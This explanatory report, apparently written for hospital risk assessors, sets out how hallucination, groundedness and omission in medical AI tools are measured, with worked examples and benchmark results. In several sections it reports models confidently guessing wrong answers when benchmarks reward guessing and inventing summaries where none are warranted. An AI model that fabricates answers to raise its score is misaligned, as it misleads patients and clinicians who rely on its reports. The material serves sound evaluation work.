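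Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can be very different. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, a hallucination rate of 4.2%, changed it to 2% on launch day and then changed it back. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for the same model at max effort. The two companies used different tests, and perhaps different denominators. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of test questions. A rate published with so little detail is almost useless in a risk assessment.

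### Do tests teach models to guess?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses a random date, and no chance if it answers "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why hallucination persists. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

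Kalai and colleagues' argument has two steps. The first concerns the early stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

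Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose that the test state a confidence target, t, in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model that has probability q of being right can then expect to earn

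q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

from answering, which is more than zero only when q is greater than t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that search documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4, so answering pays only at 80% confidence or more.

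Negative marking is an old idea in school exams and in research on hallucination. In the journal version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues emphasize telling the model the penalty (an "open rubric") and applying it to the well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly argues that a few extra hallucination tests won't help if the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses. This has begun to change, with Artificial Analysis's main index now giving 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate.

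*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports the argument but finds it stronger for multiple-choice tests. With four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average. On an open question it scores almost nothing, so guessing raises the score only if the model has some idea of the answer. This weakens the argument a little, though a model usually has some idea. The paper also distinguishes training on a benchmark from using it to decide which model to release. A company that never trained on the benchmark could still favour guessing by releasing whichever version scored highest.

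*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection, tracing hallucination to the architecture of language models. On this view, a model cannot detect when it lacks the facts, so better scoring might teach it to produce "I don't know" more often, but not when to do so. The 2026 results are strong evidence against this. Argon left about half the questions without a full answer and gave more than 20 right answers for every wrong one, which required it to distinguish, at least roughly, the questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't. Whether that ability is real self-knowledge makes no difference to the patient. However, the results don't show that changes in scoring produced the ability, so Kalai and colleagues' account of the cause remains unproven.

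Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. That is true for a public benchmark, but a hospital with one chatbot and a finished risk assessment is better placed to set such a penalty because it has already described the users and the harm.

The penalty for wrong answers can determine which model is safer. If each wrong answer loses k points, Fable scores about 79 − 12k and Argon about 48 − 2k, so they tie when k is roughly 3. A hospital that thinks a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer Argon, which would score 28 to Fable's −41. Fable is the better choice when wrong answers do little harm, as in a pub quiz. For urgent questions, the hospital should also penalize abstentions, because otherwise a chatbot that never answered would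 score zero. That score would have placed fourth out of 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience results.

### Long answers

For long answers, testers use the decompose-then-verify method. Min and colleagues built an early version, *FActScore* (2023), and tried it out on short biographies. Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford." The method has four steps:

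1. A language model splits the text into simple claims. Here there are four: the birthplace, the birth year, the prizes and the teaching post.
2. A search program retrieves passages about Curie from Wikipedia.
3. A second language model judges whether the passages support each claim.
4. The score is the share of claims that they support. Curie taught in Paris, so the score is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

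Min and colleagues reported a score of 58% for the ChatGPT of the time.

The score measures precision, so a model can raise it by including only claims that are likely to be supported. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia, and adds a measure of recall. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, a chosen number of true claims that a reader would want, up to a maximum of 1. The paper combines precision and recall with the same formula as BERTScore. If K is 40, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.36, and one with 36 out of 45 scores 0.85. Recall counts claims without considering their importance, so an answer with 40 supported claims about a drug's history would get full recall even if it left out the side effects.

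A related fault is that padding raises the score. If the model adds that Curie was a person, a woman and a scientist, her biography's score rises from 3 out of 4 to 6 out of 7, or 86%, although the false claim about Oxford is still there. Jiang and colleagues showed in *Core* (2024) that obvious or repeated claims could inflate scores this way, and proposed scoring only distinct, informative claims.

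Vague claims are harder to score. "Curie had a great influence on science" would pass any check. So would "this medicine may interact with some other medicines", though it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether two particular medicines are safe together. If testers exclude claims that are too vague to check meaningfully, they don't penalise a model that gives vague answers whenever it is uncertain. Counting vague claims separately seems better.

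Splitting a text into separate claims can also hide errors in how the claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) examines paragraphs that mix up two people with the same name. Such a paragraph can score well because each claim is true of one of them, even though the paragraph as a whole describes neither person accurately.

Tests in 2026 still check individual claims, but increasingly in finished work by AI agents, which can search and use other software. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) gave agents real-world financial requests. It reports the share of claims that are hallucinated, the share that nobody could confirm, and the share of responses with at least one hallucinated claim. Keeping unconfirmed claims separate is an improvement on FActScore, which counts a true claim as an error if Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

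The share of responses that contain a false claim can differ widely from the share of claims that are false. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, 26% of 30-claim responses will contain at least one false claim. If one false claim is enough to hurt somebody in a harm scenario, the share of responses is the better measure, ideally counting only false claims of the kind described in the scenario.

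Counting hallucinations also changed which agent came first in *AgenticFinBench*. When graders only checked whether a response met the requirements of the task, an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led the ranking. When they also deducted points for hallucinated claims, it fell to fourth, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first. Neighbouring ranks may not differ significantly, but eight agents had a hallucinated claim in at least 16.5% of their responses, while four GPT agents had one in at most 3.1%. Artificial Analysis applies a stricter penalty in its version of a legal benchmark, where a response gets no credit for the task if it makes a single important claim that the case documents don't support.

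### From a public benchmark to one deployment

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the winning financial agent, had a hallucination rate of 92% on AA-Omniscience at max effort, but at most 3.1% of its responses in the financial test contained a hallucinated claim. The two rates have different denominators, and the model had to answer obscure questions from memory on AA-Omniscience, whereas the financial agent could use tools. Rejecting the model because of its 92% rate would have ruled out the best agent for the financial work.

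Public benchmarks are usually harder than everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on leading models to check that they were difficult enough. Artificial Analysis later removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Hard questions are useful for comparing models, but the error rate on them is weak evidence of how often a patient with an ordinary question will get a false answer.

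The benchmarks are too easy in one respect, because their questions are clear. Jackson and colleagues changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A real user would probably type the original question. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions with missing context, and models that answered them were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 27 of 471 such answers mentioned the missing context or stated the model's assumptions.

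The subject and language of the questions also matter. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score overall and in law, but Grok 4 led in health and GPT-5.1 in business. Those models are out of date, but a hospital still has good reason to look at the health score before the overall one. All the questions were in English, so the results are weak evidence about a chatbot that answers patients in Polish.

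The possibility that models may have memorised a public benchmark's answers in training is less of a concern here than one might expect. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a mean difference of only 0.2 points between net scores on its public and private questions.

A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients can reasonably use a public benchmark to shortlist models. To estimate the error rate for its risk assessment, it needs questions its own patients have asked, in their own words, including vague and misspelled ones. Pharmacists can write the reference answers and date them, since advice on medicines changes. The test should run on the complete chatbot, with the same instructions, search tools and effort setting that patients will get. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If the hospital instructs its chatbot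 always to be helpful, the chatbot may well guess more often than the published rate suggests.

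## How is groundedness in source material measured?

When a system works from a document, testers can check its output against that document instead of against the world. For each claim, they ask whether the source supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Then

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

The transcript supports every claim in the constructed consultation note except "Chest clear on examination", so groundedness is 7/8, or 87.5%.

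An assessor may treat an unsupported examination finding as serious even if it is true. If software adds the same finding to every note about a cough, it will be right for most patients but wrong for many of those with pneumonia, who most need someone to listen to their chest. Checking whether the source supports the finding can reveal this problem even in notes where the finding happens to be true.

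The percentage gives every claim the same weight, so an invented examination lowers it by as much as an invented hobby does. Like any measure of precision, it also does not count missing facts.

Testers should count contradicted and unsupported claims separately, because a change to the system can affect one but not the other. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), clinicians marked the errors in discharge instructions that models wrote from a short account of a hospital stay. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, made 21 unsupported claims and 8 that contradicted the source. After the researchers trained it to prefer summaries that an automatic detector had helped to correct, unsupported claims fell to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8.

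Training the same model on instructions written by clinicians raised the total to 57 errors. The clinicians may have included things they knew from outside the source, and the model may have learned to add similar details without having the same knowledge. GPT-5 made 36 errors, more than the untrained Llama, but these are counts rather than rates, so a model that writes more is at a disadvantage.

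### Four ways to check support

One text entails another if the second follows from the first. An entailment classifier is a model, usually far smaller than a chatbot, trained to recognise this relation on many pairs of texts labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The tester enters a source passage and a claim, and the classifier returns a probability for each label. Suppose the source passage is a patient telling the doctor, "I coughed up some blood on Tuesday, just the once." The classifier might give the claim "Coughed up blood once" a probability of 0.96 for entailment, and the claim "Chest clear on examination" a probability of 0.95 for neutral.

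Classifiers need little enough computing power to run on thousands of notes, but many accept only short passages. Testers therefore cut a long transcript into pieces, score each piece on whether it entails the claim, and keep the highest score. This can fail when the evidence is split between pieces. If the doctor asks "Any temperature?" in one piece and the patient answers "No, nothing like that" in the next, neither line alone entails "No fever".

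A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether the source supports a claim. It can usually read the whole transcript at once. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that such judges do as well as specialised metrics or better, though at a higher cost.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters a great deal. Microsoft's *Evaluation and monitoring metrics for generative AI*, documentation for its Azure AI Studio service, describes both an entailment classifier and a prompted judge. The judge must give a 5 if the answer follows logically from the source, and a 1 if the answer is logically false or the judge cannot tell, so an invented finding and a reversed one get the same score. A better prompt would present one claim at a time, allow three verdicts and require the judge to copy out the passage it relied on. A text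 search can then confirm that the passage exists in the source.

Question-based checks work less directly:

1. A model writes questions that the output answers, such as "What did the chest examination show?"
2. A model answers each question from the output alone. Here the answer is "clear".
3. A model answers the same question from the source alone, or reports that the source has no answer.
4. The tester compares the two answers.

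If the answer from the source differs from the answer in the output, that suggests a contradiction, and if the source has no answer, that suggests an unsupported claim. The tester can also see which detail is wrong, which helps with a long sentence about a drug, its dose and its start date. The weak point is the first step, because the method misses any error that no question covers. The comparison can also go wrong when the two answers use different words for the same thing.

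Citation checks suit systems that attach references to their answers. They need to measure both the share of citations that support their claims and the share of claims that have a citation. A system could score 100% on the first measurement by citing a source only for its safest claim. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains five claims, four of them have one citation each, and three of those citations support their claims. Then 75% of the citations support their claims and 80% of the claims have a citation, but only 60% of the claims have a citation that supports them.

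Some services include a groundedness check. A request in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* contains an answer, a list of facts to check it against and a citation threshold. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer but better-supported citations, so testers need to record the setting with the result.

A claim can fail a citation check and still be grounded, because the support may be in a passage that the system didn't cite. But a citation to the wrong passage is nearly as bad as no citation for a patient who clicks on it to check a dose.

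### Paraphrase and inference

All four methods need a rule for what counts as support. Raters can easily agree that a transcript supports a claim that repeats it, but they often disagree when the claim rephrases the transcript or draws a conclusion from it.

If a 58-year-old patient has smoked continuously since age 28, "smoked for 30 years" follows by subtraction. "No fever" follows less securely from "I haven't felt hot", because people can have a fever without noticing. "Type 2 diabetes" is a reasonable guess about someone who takes metformin, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. A rater with medical training may accept "type 2 diabetes" without noticing that it is a guess.

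Published tests differ in how much inference they allow. Microsoft's prompt accepts whatever follows logically from the source, which would include the subtraction. Vectara, which sells software for finding and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard on which models must summarise articles under the instruction "Do not infer". Read strictly, that instruction would forbid even the subtraction.

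The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose the patient in the constructed consultation had mentioned metformin but never diabetes. The note's claim "Age 58, type 2 diabetes" would then be half supported and half inferred. A lenient rater would still give the note 7/8 (87.5%), and a strict one would give it 6/8 (75%).

Belem and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Their judge compared each point in a summary with a list of reference points and decided whether the match was full, partial or absent. Counting partial matches as errors instead of correct answers changed the results by less than 5% for news articles but by about 30% for conversations. Consultation notes come from conversations, so a published groundedness rate for a note-writing tool means little unless readers also know how partial support was counted.

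Testers can write down which inferences they allow, with examples. They might allow arithmetic and standard medical synonyms but not a diagnosis inferred from a drug. They can also add a fourth verdict, "needs inference", and report the rate with and without those claims. Raters who disagree about whether the source supports a diagnosis of diabetes can usually agree that the diagnosis was inferred.

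### When the system finds its own source

A hospital chatbot might search a collection of patient leaflets and pass the best matches to a language model, which answers from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It adds new sources of error, because the search can miss the relevant leaflet or the leaflet itself can be wrong.

Suppose a patient asks the chatbot when to stop taking iron tablets before a colonoscopy, and the hospital's current advice is seven days. The table shows three ways the chatbot could get this wrong and which checks would detect each.

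| Fault | Example | Is the passage about the right question? | Does the passage support the answer? | Does the answer match a pharmacist's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage | The search returns a leaflet on a different procedure, and the chatbot correctly repeats its advice to keep taking the tablets | No | Yes | No |
| Misreading | The search returns the right leaflet, but the chatbot answers "one day" | Yes | No | No |
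| Out-of-date passage | The search returns an old leaflet with a five-day limit, and the chatbot answers "five days" | Yes | Yes | No |

Checking the chatbot's answer against the retrieved passage catches only the misreading, so a chatbot could score 100% for groundedness while giving patients dangerous advice from old leaflets. Comparing its answer with the pharmacist's catches all three faults but doesn't identify the cause, so the hospital wouldn't know whether to repair the search, change the model or update the leaflets.

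IMDA recommends testing the whole application first and then its components if the results fall short. For the search component, the tester marks which leaflet answers each test question. The usual metric is the share of questions for which that leaflet is among the passages the search returns. If the leaflet is missing for 10 questions out of 100, the tester can supply it by hand and run those questions again. The search was at fault for any that the chatbot now answers correctly.

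An evaluator cannot tell from the chatbot's behaviour that a leaflet is out of date. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the pharmacist's exposes the problem only if the pharmacist works from current guidance. If the pharmacist copies the reference answer from the same old leaflet, the chatbot passes every check in the table. Someone therefore has to check the dates and content of the leaflets.

Metrics that come with testing software can also hide a search failure. One of Microsoft's prompts for judging an answer's relevance tells the judge to give the top score, 5, if it cannot write a reference answer because the search found no relevant documents. A team that averaged these scores would count its worst search failures as top-scoring answers.

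An answer can also be true but ungrounded. The chatbot might ignore an irrelevant leaflet and answer "seven days" from what the model learned in training. Microsoft's definition counts that answer as ungrounded because nobody can verify it against the sources. The strict definition makes sense here because, if the hospital changed its advice to ten days next month, a chatbot answering from its training would still tell patients seven.

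### FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard

Two public leaderboards test how well models stick to a text, and their results for the same models are far apart.

FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The requests include question answering, summarization and rewriting in finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark with 1,719 examples. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, which keeps the same prompts but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge passes a response only if the document supports every claim that needs support, and the final score is the average of the two judges' scores.

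Vague claims pass groundedness checks easily, so the judges also fail any response that doesn't properly address the request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told only that it is renewable and clean, with "some challenges too".

Vectara's leaderboard uses a simpler task. Each model summarises about 7,700 articles, roughly half of them complex texts such as technical manuals, and no summary may exceed 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count, but Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

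| | FACTS Grounding v2 | Vectara |
|---|---|---|
| Date of results | December 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Judge | Two large language models | One classifier |
| Evasive or missing answer | Failure | Refusals excluded |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% of responses fail | 13.6% of summaries hallucinated |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 45.3% | Over 10% |

The two columns measure different things. The FACTS figures include evasive answers, so they aren't hallucination rates. Response length probably matters too, because both tests fail a whole response for a single bad claim. If each claim had a 1% chance of error, 14% of 15-claim summaries and 30% of 36-claim answers would fail. These lengths are invented, but they show that a gap of this size could appear even if the error rate per claim were the same.

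The judges also add some uncertainty. On 320 responses that people had also rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. A judge that passed every response would have agreed 79% of the time, even though it would never catch an error. This is a good reason not to take small differences between models seriously.

More capable models didn't reliably do better on either test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard, 3.3%, while several leading reasoning models exceeded 10%. Reasoning models may do worse because they draw more conclusions from a text, which the prompt forbids. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on FACTS Grounding, below its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74.2%, even though it did much better on questions answered from memory.

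Other models also score differently on memory and groundedness. OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on the memory questions and 36.2% on groundedness, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% and 62.1%. A hospital that chose note-writing software from a ranking of factual accuracy could easily pick a less grounded model.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are of little use in judging the software a hospital would buy today. Vectara's finding that hallucination rates rise with the length and complexity of the article is more likely to hold for newer models. A test on short, tidy transcripts would probably underestimate the error rate on a rambling 40-minute consultation.

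### Summaries of several documents

A doctor who takes over a patient's care may want one summary of a dozen letters and test results. Belem and colleagues studied this kind of task by asking five models to summarise the points about a particular topic in sets of two to ten news articles or conversations. They reported that up to 45% of the content was hallucinated in the news summaries and up to 75% in the conversation summaries.

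Those figures include more than fabrications, because Belem and colleagues compared the summaries with a list of reference points on the requested topic, not with the documents. They counted a point as hallucinated if it matched nothing on the list, so true statements about other topics and bland opening remarks counted too. When they checked more than 700 points by hand against pairs of documents, most of the errors were of these two kinds. Of GPT-4o's 55 errors in one set of news summaries, none was a fabrication and 12 misrepresented a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. Across the models, fabrications made up 0% to 9% of the errors in news.

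A risk assessment that quoted the 75% as a rate of unsupported claims would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but some of the patterns are still worth testing for in a current system.

Increasing the number of documents from two to ten changed the hallucination rate by about 5 percentage points or less for most models, though the summaries missed more of the reference points. A point's position in the summary mattered more. Apart from a few general remarks at the start, later points were less accurate than earlier ones, so a rater who checks only the first half of each summary will probably underestimate the error rate.

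The models performed worst when there was nothing to report. Belem and colleagues asked them to summarise topics that the documents didn't cover, and told them to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway up to 44% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79%. The models made this mistake more often when they were given more documents. A test set for medical summaries should therefore include requests with no answer in the record, such as one for the history of a heart condition that the patient has never had.

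Belem and colleagues used documents that didn't contradict each other, but medical records often do. For example, a March letter may list warfarin among a patient's drugs, and a June letter may record that the cardiologist stopped it. If a summary lists warfarin as a current drug, the March letter supports it, so a method that searches for the best-matching passage will pass the claim. The tester has to check each claim against all the documents and decide beforehand which one takes precedence when they conflict. For current medication, that should normally be the most recent letter that mentions the drug.

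## How is the omission of important information measured?

Testers have to look for omissions by starting from the source, because a groundedness check cannot find a fact that the output leaves out. They also have to decide which facts the reader needs, since a summary is supposed to leave some things out.

ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article from Singapore's Civil Service College, gives the example of meeting minutes that record the final decisions but leave out the objections. Someone who only has to carry out the decisions may not need the objections, but someone reviewing the policy a year later would. In another example, a summary of a person's history doesn't mention that they support a seriously ill relative, so a case worker who reads it may misjudge how much time and money the person has.

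Researchers have studied omission far less than hallucination. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, searched the papers from EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language technology, and found 64 about hallucination and one about omission. He suspects this is partly because omissions are harder to detect.

### Listing the required facts

To count omissions, testers can list the required facts for each test case before they see any output. For the consultation note, a clinician would read the transcript and list what the next doctor needs to know. For a chatbot that answers general questions about medicines, a pharmacist could list what a safe answer to each test question must mention.

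Raters who see the output first may let it influence what they consider important, and they are likely to miss some omissions even if it doesn't. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026, *CARE*) found that unaided clinicians caught only 50.4% of the omissions.

Reiter points out that unimportant details can make a text less useful, so the list of facts to check for shouldn't include small talk about parking. The remaining facts still differ in importance, so testers usually weight them. The Pyramid method (2004) gives each fact a weight equal to the number of human-written summaries that include it. That is reasonable for news, but in medicine it may give little weight to a fact that most writers forget and whose omission could hurt someone.

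A risk assessment gives a better basis for the weights. Each weight should reflect how severe the harm would be if the fact were missing, and how likely the omission is to lead to that harm (P2 in ISO 14971). It shouldn't reflect how often the software omits the fact, because the test measures that.

The people who will act on the notes should set the weights, preferably without the developer, who may know which facts the software tends to miss. More than one clinician should be involved, because clinicians can disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) showed two clinicians 250 possible omissions from AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician judged 141 clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71. A cautious rule would be to treat a fact as critical if either clinician does.

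### Coverage of the constructed note

Suppose the clinicians give a weight of 5 each to the penicillin allergy, the coughed-up blood and the chest X-ray. They give 3 each to the diabetes, metformin, cough, smoking and low mood, and 1 each to the absence of fever and the question about travel vaccines. (A psychiatric nurse would probably give low mood more than 3.) The weights add up to 32.

weighted coverage = total weight of the reported facts / total weight of the required facts

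The note leaves out the allergy, the smoking and the low mood, whose weights add up to 11. Its coverage is 7/10 unweighted and 21/32 (66%) weighted. The table compares this note with three other possible notes about the same consultation.

| Note | Facts left out | Unweighted coverage | Weighted coverage | All critical facts present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed note | Allergy, smoking, low mood | 70% | 66% | No |
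| Note B | X-ray, smoking, low mood | 70% | 66% | No |
| Note C | Allergy | 90% | 84% | No |
| Note D | Smoking, low mood | 80% | 81% | Yes |

The constructed note and Note B get identical scores, although only a doctor reading Note B would know not to prescribe amoxicillin. Note C scores higher than Note D on both measures, even though only Note C omits the allergy.

Weighting the allergy more heavily would put Note C below Note D, but the problem would return when testers averaged the scores. If software missed the allergy in one note out of 100 and omitted nothing else, its average weighted coverage would be 99.8%.

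Critical facts therefore need their own pass-or-fail test. A note that leaves out any fact with a weight of 5 fails, however much else it includes. Testers should also compare the miss rate for each kind of critical fact with its threshold in the risk assessment. Coverage is still useful for choosing between systems that pass, and a low score may help testers notice missing facts, such as low mood, that have no threshold.

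### Coverage and length

Software that pasted the entire transcript into the medical record would score 100% for coverage and groundedness and pass every test for critical facts, but the note would be useless to a colleague with two minutes to read it. Testers should therefore report the length of outputs alongside their coverage, or give every system the same word limit.

*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) compared AI summaries of local government meetings with summaries written by people. The team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro transcripts and minutes of meetings in Clayton County (Georgia), Cleveland and Long Beach (New York), and asked for short summaries of about 200 words and long ones of about 500. It used three different prompts for each length and ran every prompt five times.

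All the tools except Gemini beat the human writers on the short summaries, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The tools' long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions, and more hallucinations than the short ones. The human writers spent three to four hours on each long summary, while the tools took about a minute.

The result for long summaries is weaker evidence than it looks. The team counted only the facts in the human summary as relevant, so a tool that chose different but equally important facts would have lost marks. The models tested are also out of date. Even so, an organisation that tested a tool only on short summaries could badly overestimate its coverage on long ones.

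### Checking for facts on the list

People can check the critical facts by hand. Three critical facts in each of 400 notes make 1,200 checks, which take less than seven hours at 20 seconds each. Writing the lists takes much longer. Testers may want software to do some of the checking for the full lists.

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) investigated three automatic methods. One uses an entailment classifier to run a groundedness check in reverse. The tester enters the note as the passage and "The patient is allergic to penicillin" as the claim. If the note doesn't entail the claim, the fact is missing.

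In the second method, a model answers questions using only the note, such as "Is the patient allergic to any medicines?" If it answers "not stated", the note has an omission. The questions have to come from the list of required facts, since questions written from the note wouldn't cover an allergy that the note left out. The model must also be told that it can answer "not stated", or it may guess.

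The third method is to ask a language model directly what is missing. This needs no list, but the model has to judge importance, and models' judgements of importance have matched people's only weakly. A model may also mark an omission as a failure of groundedness rather than of coverage. This tended to happen when Philips used a language model to score the conclusions of radiology reports, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. Two radiologists disagreed with the model's completeness scores in 49 of 140 judgements, more often than with its scores for accuracy, clarity or groundedness.

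A cheaper method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those BERTScore uses. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) introduces EmbedKDECheck, a tool that runs on small models. It estimates how densely the summary's embeddings cluster in each region of meaning, then flags parts of the source that fall in regions where the summary has few or no embeddings. The paper reports satisfactory results on a French dataset that medical experts had validated.

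The method does not measure clinical importance, as Lin and colleagues point out. It could also miss the allergy in the constructed consultation, because a sentence about penicillin may have an embedding close to that of "Takes metformin".

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) compared several methods on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The summaries in each pair were identical except that one left out a fact, such as a quantity or the reason for a decision. The score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. An English adaptation of EmbedKDECheck scored 0.501. The best existing method, an entailment classifier, scored only 0.640. Several of the existing methods were local adaptations, so the originals might have done better, and larger models probably would have.

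Karkehabadi and colleagues' own method changes the source instead of searching the summary. In the constructed consultation, it would work like this:

1. A language model calculates how probable the note is, given the transcript.
2. The tester changes "penicillin" to another drug in the transcript and leaves the note as it is.
3. The model calculates the probability of the same note again.
4. If the note mentions penicillin, it should now be much less probable. If its probability hardly changes, the note probably leaves out the allergy.

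This method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model, when averaged over up to three replacements for each fact. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affected the probability. With a single replacement per fact, the scores ranged from 0.713 to 0.779, and correcting for rewording lowered them to between 0.591 and 0.624. The method therefore partly detects shared wording, and it isn't accurate enough to decide whether a note is safe. It also needs someone to choose the facts first.

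### Letting software decide what matters

Writing a list for every test case is slow, so some researchers have tried to automate the judgement of importance. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) proposes weighing each omission by its effect on a diagnosis. A language model extracts the facts from a doctor-patient conversation, finds the ones missing from the summary, and suggests up to ten possible diagnoses. It then rates each missing fact as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).

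A second score measures how unusual the evidence is. If a fact is one of n facts that point to the same underlying process, it gets 1/n. Fever, chills and a headache might all suggest inflammation, so each would get a third of a point, while the only fact that suggests a rare infection would get a full point. The method takes the higher of the two scores for each missing fact and adds up the results.

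This has the advantage of making importance depend on the case. Schumacher and colleagues give the example of a patient's love of iceberg lettuce, which is normally irrelevant but could be critical if the doctor suspects a *Listeria* infection.

Three doctors checked 330 of the model's judgements about facts. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. The doctors could see some of the model's answers before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. The study also found no significant correlation between BERTScore and the number or weight of omissions in GPT-4's summaries, which adds to the evidence against BERTScore as a measure of omissions.

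However, weighting facts by their effect on diagnosis has a serious gap, because it tends to undervalue facts that matter for treatment. A penicillin allergy doesn't change the possible causes of a cough, so its omission would probably get only 0.1 points. A hospital could also ask the model how each fact affects treatment, but it would still need to compare the weights with its own harm scenarios.

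Lin and colleagues' tool, OmitEHR, learns which information is important from what doctors included in past summaries. They had a language model label which sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital stays were reflected in the doctor's summary, then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new patient, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to include, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them.

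In 24 of 25 AI summaries, the tool found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. Lin and colleagues measured how many of its warnings were right but not how many omissions it missed, so it can't show that a summary is complete. Measuring missed omissions would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per patient. The tool can also reproduce doctors' own omissions. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention low mood in their summaries, it will learn to treat low mood as unimportant.

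Bedi and colleagues let a hospital choose the share of omissions their software may miss, and suggest a lower share where missing content could do more harm, as in medication plans for patients going home. The software sets its thresholds for importance and coverage to meet that target. In their main experiments the target was 15%. To meet it on the three collections with the longest documents, the software had to flag 62% to 72% of the sentences in the source, so a clinician who read every flagged sentence would reread most of the record.

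In the 75 clinician reviews, the software and the clinicians together identified 79.0% of omissions. The share the clinicians identified rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, so they evidently passed over some of the omissions the software flagged.

ETHOS doubts that testing in advance can ever be enough, because the same tool may summarise any document for any reader. It recommends software that groups the omitted material by theme, so that users can skim it and notice gaps. This makes sense for a general-purpose assistant, but a consultation note has a fairly predictable set of readers, so a list of required facts can cover most of what they need.

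### SmartGuideline: refusing to answer

SmartGuideline is an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from official UK guidance and is meant to withhold an answer when it lacks the information. Its developer, AutoMedica, tested it in the MHRA's AI Airlock, a pilot scheme for studying the regulation of medical AI. UK doctors answered clinical questions using either SmartGuideline or GPT-4o, without knowing which, and reviewers checked the outputs by hand.

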